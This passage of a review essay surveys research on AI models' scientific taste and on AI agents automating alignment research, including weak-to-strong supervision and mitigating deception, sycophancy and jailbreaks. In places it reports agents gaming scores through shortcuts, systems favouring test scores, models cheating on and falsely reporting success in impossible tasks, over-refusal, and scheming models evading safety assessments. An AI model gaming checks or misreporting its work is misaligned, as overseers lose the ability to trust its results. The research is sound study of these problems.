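A copy of scientists' taste could still be nearly as useful as the original. If scores follow a bell curve, 69% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the judge's scores and the scientist's ratings. Suppose those ratings correlate with the value of a test at 0.3, as in the earlier model of a laboratory, and 41% of their variation is noise. If the judge's own errors are unrelated to value, its scores would correlate with value at about 0.28. Its errors are nearly offset because it leaves out much of the noise in the ratings. But even a perfect copy of the scientists'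 stable opinions would reach only 0.39, because it would keep all their biases.

### Citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained judges on citations instead. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair clearly more cited than the other. The judge reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. The team trained it with reinforcement learning rather than the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge attempts each pair several times, and training makes responses like those that picked the more-cited paper more likely.

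In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best judge scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training, and did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so a large general model can evidently already predict fairly well which papers attract citations.

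The judge could also predict which of two papers had received higher review scores (88.5% accuracy) or more attention online (86.3%). Tong and colleagues see this as evidence that it had learned something general about scientific value. We would also expect this result if the judge had learned to recognise salience, since online attention mostly measures salience.

Citations favour crowded topics, because a paper on a heavily studied gene has more potential citers than an equally good paper on a neglected one. A judge trained on citations would probably favour tests of genes that have already been tested often. Tong and colleagues' controls partly address this concern, since the training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when the two papers came from the same faculty member or covered closely matched topics. But they acknowledge that these controls cannot remove every bias,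 and that some important papers attract few citations at first. Abstracts also usually report results, which a scientist choosing an experiment doesn't yet have.

### Journal decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested models on a task closer to the choice a scientist faces. They reduced published papers to short pitches containing the research question and theoretical framing, without the methods or results. They trained models to predict from each pitch which of four journal tiers had published the paper. Across eight social sciences, the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

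In management, the team also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to judge the pitches. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, against 59.2% for the best trained model. The editors were at a disadvantage, since only about three of them rated each pitch, while the model had learned from 4,479 labelled examples. The comparison shows that journals' decisions are partly predictable from the idea alone, but not that the model is better than an editor at recognising a good idea.

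Eleven leading models without the training averaged only 31.1% on the management pitches, and six of them never put a pitch in the lowest tier. But when asked to pick the better of two pitches, an untrained GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time, and training raised this to 84.3%. The untrained model could rank ideas fairly well, so it probably struggled with the first task largely because it didn't know where journals draw the line between tiers.

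Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. Journals also tend to prefer positive results, so a judge trained on their decisions might mark down null hypotheses, which models already seldom propose. Journal standards change too. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent papers, while the same model trained on newer decisions scored 58.3%. The version trained on older decisions also labelled about 50% too many pitches "exceptional".

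| Source | What the judge predicts | After training | Without training | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues, biology | which hypothesis a scientist rated higher | 62–69% | 53–61% (direct comparison, all fields) | 50% |
| Tong and colleagues | which paper had more citations, in both orders | 82.7% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) | 25% |
| Gong and colleagues, management | which of four journal tiers published the paper | 59.2% | 31.1% (average of 11 models) | 25% |

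### The defence of community judgment

Tong and colleagues defend learning from the community by appealing to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that agreement among competent critics could serve as a measure of good taste. Scientists also tend to cite work they build on, so citations partly reflect whether a finding or method proved useful. Citations are therefore a more direct measure of outcomes than ratings by people who have only read a proposal.

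Gong and colleagues argue that although individual reviewers barely agree with one another, journals combine thousands of their decisions over decades, which cancels out much of the noise. In their view, a model can learn the resulting pattern even if no editor can put it into words.

Training a judge on many people's decisions reduces noise, for the same reason that a panel judges better than one of its members, but it does not correct a preference that nearly everyone shares. Chemists' habit of using the same few amines came from many separate decisions, and a judge trained on those decisions would have recommended the same amines. The records also leave out ideas that nobody pursued or published.

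Gong and colleagues propose using their models for triage and having people handle the cases where the model is unsure. The models averaged 94.6% accuracy on the 10% of pitches where they were most confident. Triage would save editors a lot of reading, but a model that correctly predicts which journal would publish an idea can still misjudge whether the idea is worth testing.

A judge's errors can do more damage when the judge is used to train another model. Tong and colleagues used one of their judges to train a model that proposes research ideas. In each round, the model wrote several ideas, the judge compared every pair, and ideas that won more comparisons earned a higher reward. Three other language models then compared the trained model's ideas with the original model's and chose the trained model's 81.5% of the time.

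However, the figure was already 73.0% when the team took the reward from a judge not trained on citations. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to produce ideas that language models rate highly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. If the ideas became more appealing without becoming more valuable, choosing among them by appeal would work less well than before.

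### What models propose and pick by themselves

Language models also show preferences that nobody deliberately taught them. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked for a new idea. Of the human papers, 12.1% set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas. People replaced a faulty part of a method, or separated two things that others had confused, more often than the models did.

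The task may have encouraged the models to propose combining papers, since the prompt listed several and asked for gaps across them. Chen and colleagues tried other wordings and found the same tendency. It grew stronger when they let two of the models reason at length before answering, and in one of them the share of connecting ideas rose from 50% to 71%. Bao and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning models produced more varied hypotheses. Both results can hold, because Bao and colleagues measured differences in meaning, and ideas on quite different subjects can all be formed in the same way.

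*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared models' proposals with what researchers went on to do. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, using a library of papers from 2025 and earlier. The team then measured how much of the content of 2026 papers matched something in the proposals. The overlap was only 18% of that among the 2026 papers themselves. The models anticipated researchers' problems and motivations much more often than their methods, and writing up to 17 times as many proposals did little to close the gap.

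Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' proposals with no human counterpart were weaker ideas rather than promising ones that people had overlooked. They asked eleven reviewers to rate a mixture of proposals and papers without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 100 for expected success, the papers averaged 71, the proposals 50, and the proposals with no human counterpart 47.

That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. Reviewers correctly guessed that the AI proposals were machine-written 86% of the time, so they were hardly blind to the source. Expected success is also only an opinion about an untested idea, and such opinions predicted little when Si and colleagues had researchers carry out the ideas. Overlap with human papers doesn't establish quality either, since Llama 4 Scout's proposals overlapped the most but received the lowest ratings of the six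 models.

Some of the models' choices are unrelated to an idea's content. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested how two AI research systems from 2025 choose benchmarks. They created 20 datasets of varying difficulty, gave them meaningless five-letter names, shuffled the list for each run and asked the systems to pick four. One of the systems, Agent Laboratory, picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. This is a pure case of salience, because a dataset's position in the list was unrelated to its merit.

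When the list of datasets included the best previous score on each, 47% of The AI Scientist-v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without those scores. Researchers who pick easy benchmarks make their methods look good, and the system may have learned the habit from their papers, though the experiment cannot show whether it did.

Both systems also let test results influence which experiments they reported. Each system scores several completed projects and picks the best. Luo and colleagues swapped the projects' test scores while leaving the training and validation scores unchanged, and found that the systems favoured projects with high test scores even when the other results were poor. This makes reported results look better than they should, since a project can score well on one test by luck. An automated audit detected such problems with 51% accuracy,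 close to chance, when given only the final papers, and with 74% accuracy when given the systems' logs and code as well.

Bao and colleagues also warn that when one model judges another's ideas, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions more than scientific quality, because both have learned from similar data. Such a judge might rank machine-written ideas above better human ones. This bias would do less harm in ranking a list written by a single model, because every idea would benefit about equally.

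### Judging taste by results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how quickly a researcher's experiments produce results, instead of asking anyone which experiments look promising. The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The researcher, who can be a person or a model, proposes an experiment, a separate AI agent codes and runs it, and the researcher uses the result to plan the next one. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip common in AI data centres. Because the same agent does all the programming, differences in coding skill should matter little.

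The main score is a compute multiplier. If the best human attempt reaches a result after 20 hours of computing and a model reaches it after 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The team recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the human standard.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 | not given |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
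| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Best human attempts | 1 | by definition |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Claude Opus 5.5 therefore needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempts. The interval is wide because there are few tasks and the multipliers vary greatly between them, but all of it is above the human standard. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, and an expert's cost $9,123.

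The models still had weaknesses as experimenters. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the results varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky result for an improvement.

An AI judge can learn different things from experimental outcomes than from experts' preferences. Suppose the kidney laboratory tests both drugs and only the antifungal works. Training on that outcome would raise the judge's score for the antifungal, and probably for other unfamiliar drugs, whereas training on the group leader's preferences would lower those scores. The judge trained on her preferences would also count as less accurate if it disagreed with her. This may be why Wen and colleagues' system, which was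 trained on measured results, could beat a panel of experts at predicting which method would perform best. The TASTE benchmark instead scores models by how closely they agree with experts' preferences.

Models trained on past outcomes still have the selective-labels problem, as did the model that Jia and colleagues trained on chemists' own reactions. In TasteVal, researchers can get a result for almost any experiment the rules allow, so they can discover that an unattractive idea works. This freedom has not yet led to much originality. In a sample of 540 of the models' final submissions, an AI reviewer found no component that was new to the literature, and it found none in the human submissions either.

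TasteVal also gives every researcher a problem and, normally, a way to score progress on it, so it doesn't test how well they choose which problem to study. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked tasks whose results are quick and easy to measure, and they warn that this may overstate how well the models would do in frontier research.

The team withheld the score on four tasks to see how much the models depended on it, telling the models only that a hidden measure existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. In nearly every run, the models built their own tests in response, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the hidden score poorly.

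## Alignment research that can be scored automatically

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, and to find out when they don't. Their work includes training models not to deceive users and working out how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) stresses that many alignment questions have no clear measure of success. Some, however, are outcome-gradable, meaning that a measurement can score the result without anyone's opinion. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran two experiments on such tasks. AI agents proposed methods, tested them and used the scores to decide what to try next, so no person had to pick the promising ideas. The experiments help show how much research taste matters when a test takes little time and money.

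### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies a small version of the problem of supervising a more capable system. A weak language model stands in for the human supervisor and a stronger one for the advanced AI. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. Ideally, the strong model ends up better than the weak one because its existing knowledge keeps it from copying the mistakes.

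The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 65%, the PGR is 0.25. Earlier attempts to raise this score had made little progress. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several changes to the basic method and saw possible signs of a consistent gain from only one.

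In the main experiment, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' run cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The authors' score of 0.23 is a weak baseline for human taste, because they were tuning existing methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents' score of 0.97 is probably too high, because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so tune their methods to the test. They also sometimes raised their score through shortcuts that did nothing to solve the problem.

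Results on other kinds of data are more informative. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at programming.

The team also tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not extract the larger model's preferences well, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the full account it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 remains untested at that scale.

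### Ideas the authors expected to fail

Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. They describe one of the agents' methods as alien. It compares the teacher's labels with the way the strong model internally groups similar examples, and keeps the half of the examples where the two fit best. It scored 0.75. A simpler method, which trains first on the examples where the teacher's confidence was highest, scored 0.68.

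These surprises are consistent with an earlier study, also led by Jiaxin Wen, in which experts did poorly at guessing which of two AI methods had worked better. But the newer paper includes no forecasts from before the experiment and no count of the directions that failed as expected, so the surprises are weak evidence about how often the authors' taste was wrong.

During development, the team also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. Agents that worked from this pool made much less progress. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the clustering but did not eliminate it.

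This looks like the gap that Si and colleagues found between proposals and finished projects, though here a model's taste was at fault. Agents committed to a fixed list also could not change course after a bad result, so some of the loss may come from ignoring feedback rather than from the ideas themselves. The team saw the pattern in development runs and did not confirm it at full scale.

The agents did best when they could organise their own work. They then ran small experiments to check an assumption before starting a full training run, much as Peirce advised. Wen and colleagues contrast this with evolutionary search, which keeps and varies ideas by score alone. If a method fails because of one bad training setting, an evolutionary search may discard the whole approach, whereas an agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again. Deciding that a failed idea deserves a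 second run takes research taste, so the agents were using some taste of their own.

### Thirty ideas from researchers

The second experiment compared agents with specialists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because it is disguised). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

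The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. For each failure, the team used three to five benchmarks and combined them with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that improve all of them. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, but it would score zero if it closed none of the gap on the third. The team disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. The winning methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a measure of success).

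Twenty-eight researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The team implemented the ideas as written. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The researchers could not see how their ideas performed and then revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so the winner's curse inflates it.

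The agents' larger number of attempts could explain most of their wins. For each failure, Chen and colleagues report between one and seven human ideas and between 44 and 221 agent methods. If every idea, human or agent, were equally likely to be the best one for its failure, the agents would still win all seven contests about three times in four. This calculation ignores that agents learned from earlier attempts, but it shows that they could have won even if their typical idea was no better than a researcher's.

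Anthropic had suggested after the first experiment that generating many ideas might make up for a lack of taste, and this approach has a price advantage. The team paid researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. Five agents searching for 6.4 hours cost about $130 in model use, plus the cost of the chips.

On deception, the size of the agents' advantage over humans depends heavily on which methods are compared. Anthropic reports in its summary of the second experiment that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. But the first figure averages only the winning methods from several runs, while the second averages all the human proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one, so someone who could have picked out the best of the six proposals would have gotten much of the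 benefit from a single test. On jailbreaks, however, even the best of seven human ideas closed only 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the agents.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better with a human idea to start from. They gave the agent one idea in each of 30 new runs and let it choose its own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs performed similarly, which the team takes as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

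The agents might have found much the same ideas without the human ones. All the runs drew on surveys of the same published research. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. For sycophancy and power seeking, AI judges rated the agents' winning methods about as novel as the human ideas. Agents that started from a human idea could also abandon it after a fair trial. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the value of a researcher whose idea lies outside what the agents would find in the literature.

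### Crowding into the same approach

Agents working in parallel tend to settle on the same few approaches. To measure this, Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families of methods and calculated the entropy of the agents' choices at each moment:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If all nine agents work on one family, H is 0 bits. If six work on one family and three on another, it is 0.9, and if all nine work on different families, it is 3.2.

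The researchers compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example gets. The other team received no directions and soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training. It scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline, while the directed team's approaches stayed varied and it scored 0.97.

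Wen and colleagues conclude that if we judge taste only by the results of the chosen directions, it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. Their comparison cannot settle this because people wrote the directions, which gave the directed team human advice about where to look as well as more variety. One of the directions may just have been good. Drawing directions at random from a long list would separate the two explanations. The researchers also ran only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the gap.

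Chen and colleagues ran a larger comparison on jailbreaks, with seven teams in each of three groups. Teams in the first group received no human idea, those in the second received one idea shared by all five agents, and those in the third received a different idea for each agent. The final scores were similar. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was well within the uncertainty.

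| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's starting point | a vague direction | a detailed method |
| Teams of each kind | 1 | 7 |
| How long the extra variety lasted | throughout the run | about 20 methods |
| Effect on the final score | large gain | none visible |

Different starting ideas made the jailbreak teams more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared an idea. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. The experiment shows that a varied start did not help, but not what lasting variety would have done. Vague directions may last longer because an agent can test a detailed method and drop it if it fails, while a broad instruction still applies after any one method fails.

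Chen and colleagues report that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with their performance. Across the ten main runs, diversity stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while the best score kept rising. This is only weak evidence that diversity doesn't help, because the best score so far can never fall, whatever the agents explore. The teams also reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, before many of them had settled on one approach. Early exploration may have helped, but the first improvements are usually the easiest to find in any search.

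Other research gives some support for diversity. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* cites a study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that groups of agents can settle on an idea too early because of the way they interact. But when Chen and colleagues stopped the agents working on sycophancy from reading one another's results, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%. The researchers ran each version once and warn that repeated runs of the same version differed by more than this.

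In two extra runs, the team forced agents away from familiar ideas by letting them test a method only if an AI judge rated it above 60 out of 100 for how much it would surprise a researcher who knew the literature. Compared with the ordinary runs, scores were higher for sycophancy and about equal for power seeking. The team then audited the winning methods with Petri, a tool in which one model holds simulated conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour. For power seeking, the winning method from the extra run was much safer than the ordinary one, but for sycophancy it was worse.

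Zhong and colleagues concluded from reviewers' ratings that models' more unusual proposals were mostly weaker. Here the team tested the unusual proposals, and at least one was better than anything the ordinary search had found. Two runs are too few to establish how common such methods are, but they show that agents following their usual preferences can leave a good method untested.

### How many tests taste is worth

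The earlier model of a laboratory, with 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.3 between appeal and value, gives a rough idea of when testing more candidates can replace choosing them by taste. Suppose that only the best result matters and that each test measures value accurately. The table gives the expected value of the best candidate found, in standard deviations above the average.

| Tests | Candidates chosen at random | Candidates chosen by appeal |
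|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

With 150 random tests, the laboratory finds a better candidate than with ten tests guided by taste. A little over 50 random tests would match those ten, so this much taste helps about as much as running five times as many tests. An agent that needs half an hour on one chip per test can run the extra tests, but a kidney laboratory probably can't. Choosing by appeal still improves the result at 150 tests.

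Variety matters if methods of the same kind tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of the variation in value depends on which of ten approaches a method belongs to. If a team picks one approach at random and spends all 150 tests on it, its best method will have a value of about 1.9. If it divides the tests evenly among the ten approaches, that value rises to 2.5. If it already knows the best approach and tests only that one, the value rises to 3.0.

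A team that doesn't know which approach is best should therefore start broadly and narrow its search as results come in. This could reconcile the two experiments. The undirected agents in the first may have settled on self-training before trying enough alternatives, while those in the second started from a survey of known remedies and may have had good reason to converge. On jailbreaks, and on a failure in which models conceal their uncertainty, the agents in the second experiment switched to a different type of training once it performed better. Neither experiment measured whether the abandoned approaches would have outperformed the chosen ones with more work.

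Testing many AI-generated ideas does not always match human skill. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, about the same as the best human expert's 68.8%. The same kind of search cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1. Both tasks were scored automatically, so a lack of measurement cannot explain why the search fell short on the second. The human solution to that task may have taken far more work to develop, so the gap may reflect effort as well as taste.

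### The choices left to people

In both experiments, people chose the problems. Anthropic says it picked weak-to-strong supervision because it is unusually well suited to automation. Chen and colleagues picked failures that researchers had already studied widely, and used only benchmarks on which the model had plenty of room to improve. New or rare failures often have no benchmark, so agents of this kind cannot work on them. People tend to build benchmarks for problems that already interest them, so benchmarks may concentrate research just as ready-made probes concentrated work on familiar proteins.

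Somebody must also choose what to measure. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, and scored the team on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others for the same failure, it closed 2% and made the model worse (−12%). Three larger teams of agents that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also produced methods that barely carried over to the others. The researchers say it is hard to foresee which benchmark will lead to methods that generalise, and recommend using as many as possible.

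Researchers also use judgment when they set the rules for disqualifying a method. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring version earned 48 points, but the team disqualified it because the model had begun to refuse too many harmless requests. The best version that passed earned 22. The team had decided in advance that greater safety did not justify this loss of helpfulness. A laboratory that tolerated more refusals would have chosen a different winner from the same results.

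In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. The new wording is more accurate because people select the benchmarks and set the limits, and for some benchmarks a language model grades the answers. Settling these choices before the search begins still keeps people from adjusting them to suit a favourite method.

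After the search, people have to decide which result to trust. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking for two failures, using Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The team audited only four methods for each failure, so it cannot tell whether the benefit levels off towards the top of the ranking. If it does, the later part of the search mostly improved the benchmark score, and a laboratory could reasonably choose a simpler method from further down the list.

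## Alignment research that only people can judge

In Anthropic's two experiments, a benchmark scored every method the agents tried, but many alignment questions have no such score. Suppose a small model stops deceiving its users after a new kind of training. A benchmark can measure the improvement, but people have to judge whether the training would work on a far more capable model that nobody has built yet, and whether a hundred such results together show that a model is safe to release.

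*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls these "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which experts may reasonably disagree. The paper argues that they are especially common in alignment. Engineers can improve a model's coding by measuring its code, changing the training and measuring again, but researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the opportunity to do serious harm and watch what it does. They instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models and signals from inside the network, and then judge how much these reveal about whether the powerful model would do harm.

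This makes research taste harder to check. The kidney group eventually learns whether its three drugs work, but a team that takes on a fuzzy question may finish the project and still not know whether it chose well.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how far safety researchers agree about which projects are worth doing, and how well AI models predict their preferences. They started with 93 proposals by researchers at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals in answer to those questions.

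For each question, the model wrote 80 proposals, and a largely automated process kept three. The process favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, because Baig and colleagues had found resemblance a useful sign of quality. They acknowledge that this made the proposals better in their own judgment but less novel. The process had therefore removed many of the less familiar ideas before the researchers made their choice.

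Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety assessed the 135 remaining proposals. Four people scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it.

The team measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

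| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for the judgments that researchers felt confident about after talking, where it was 68% across just 58 comparisons. Agreement among confident judgments was 59% before discussion, and the rise could be due to chance. Baig and colleagues think discussion added something, because averaging the partners' earlier scores gave only 57%, but this difference is uncertain too.

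An AI model sorted 129 of the disagreements by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix these problems. In another 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how widely a technique would work, and an experiment might settle some of those. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. No experiment can settle these disagreements, because they are about what the research is for.

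### The part of taste that researchers share

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Chance could explain the scores of the other 18.

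The gap between 60% and 77% is an uncertain measure of how far models lag behind people. With 92 pairs, a model's score could be off by about ten points either way, and the researchers had talked to a partner while each model judged alone. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, it scored 31% when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. It seems to have favored the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions said not to, so some of its errors may come from misunderstanding the task.

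The human figure is also uncertain. Two of the ten researchers gave 65 of the 92 answers, and four gave none. Four proposals appear in 40 of the pairs, and without those pairs human agreement falls to about 70%.

Selecting for confidence and wide gaps keeps the part of taste that researchers share. This is reasonable in a benchmark, since no model could reliably match answers that other experts would contradict, but it can also keep errors that researchers share. Suppose nine of the ten researchers overrated projects that use a fashionable tool. Their confident judgments would agree, so those pairs would enter the benchmark, and a model that had learned to overrate the same projects would score well. The tenth researcher's correct judgments of those projects would look like noise.

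Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark cannot show whether the shared taste is right. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, the proposals' scores predicted little about the finished projects. Randomly assigning safety proposals in the same way would help, but people would still have to judge how much the finished work mattered.

Baig and colleagues had five models compare the proposals in each pair for novelty and ease of completion. The safety researchers tended to favour the proposals rated more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and harder to complete (−0.29 to −0.42 with ease). But scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey gave much more weight to probability than to novelty. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because the safety researchers were told to mark down ideas that added nothing to published work and not to worry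 much if a project was too long. They also didn't have to do the projects themselves.

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also ran a small test in a real selection meeting, in the first round for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They entered what they considered the best two of 40 machine-written proposals, without saying where they came from. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that a machine had written them. Two proposals are too few to prove much, but the people in the meeting rated at least one of them far lower than the team had.

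### How a safety assessment could go wrong

Some AI developers hope to use each generation of AI agents to help make the next one safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a version of this plan in which agents and people together estimate the probability that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the developer uses the new model in the next assessment. The paper argues that an assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

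People can easily check some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but on others their judgment is wrong in a consistent direction. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed without good evidence that an aether carried light. If people who share a misconception rate an agent's research, the agent will learn the misconception.

Training on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training removes 70 of the noticeable errors and none of the others. The work now has only 30 errors, but reviewers will notice just a third of them instead of four-fifths. If they assume they still catch most errors, they will trust the work too much.

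More studies may not help if their errors are correlated. Copies of one model share the same training, and human reviewers share assumptions. The paper gives the example of ten studies that each suggest a model isn't scheming but rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each study alone would double the odds that the model is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent studies would raise them to 1,024 to 1. If the studies' errors are fully correlated, the ten count as one study and the odds are only 2 to 1. Treating them as independent would make the combined assessment far too confident, even if each study stated its own uncertainty correctly.

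In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes, as an 1887 experiment and Einstein's theory of relativity did with the aether. With a powerful AI system, the developer might discover the mistake only after release, when the system could already be doing serious harm. The paper concludes that agents must do this kind of work reliably the first time.

Most of this is argument, supported by few measurements. The paper cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models sometimes present bad work as good. But the testers caught them because they knew the tasks were impossible, and the paper accepts that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. It gives no count of the errors that reviewers miss in alignment research, whether agents or people made them.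 It does suggest hiding errors in a collection of papers and seeing which ones reviewers find, which would produce such a count.

The argument depends on errors that reviewers share, but the low agreement among Baig and colleagues' researchers is a sign of noise, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Anthropic's experiments provide better evidence of correlation, because the agents in them tended to settle on the same few approaches.

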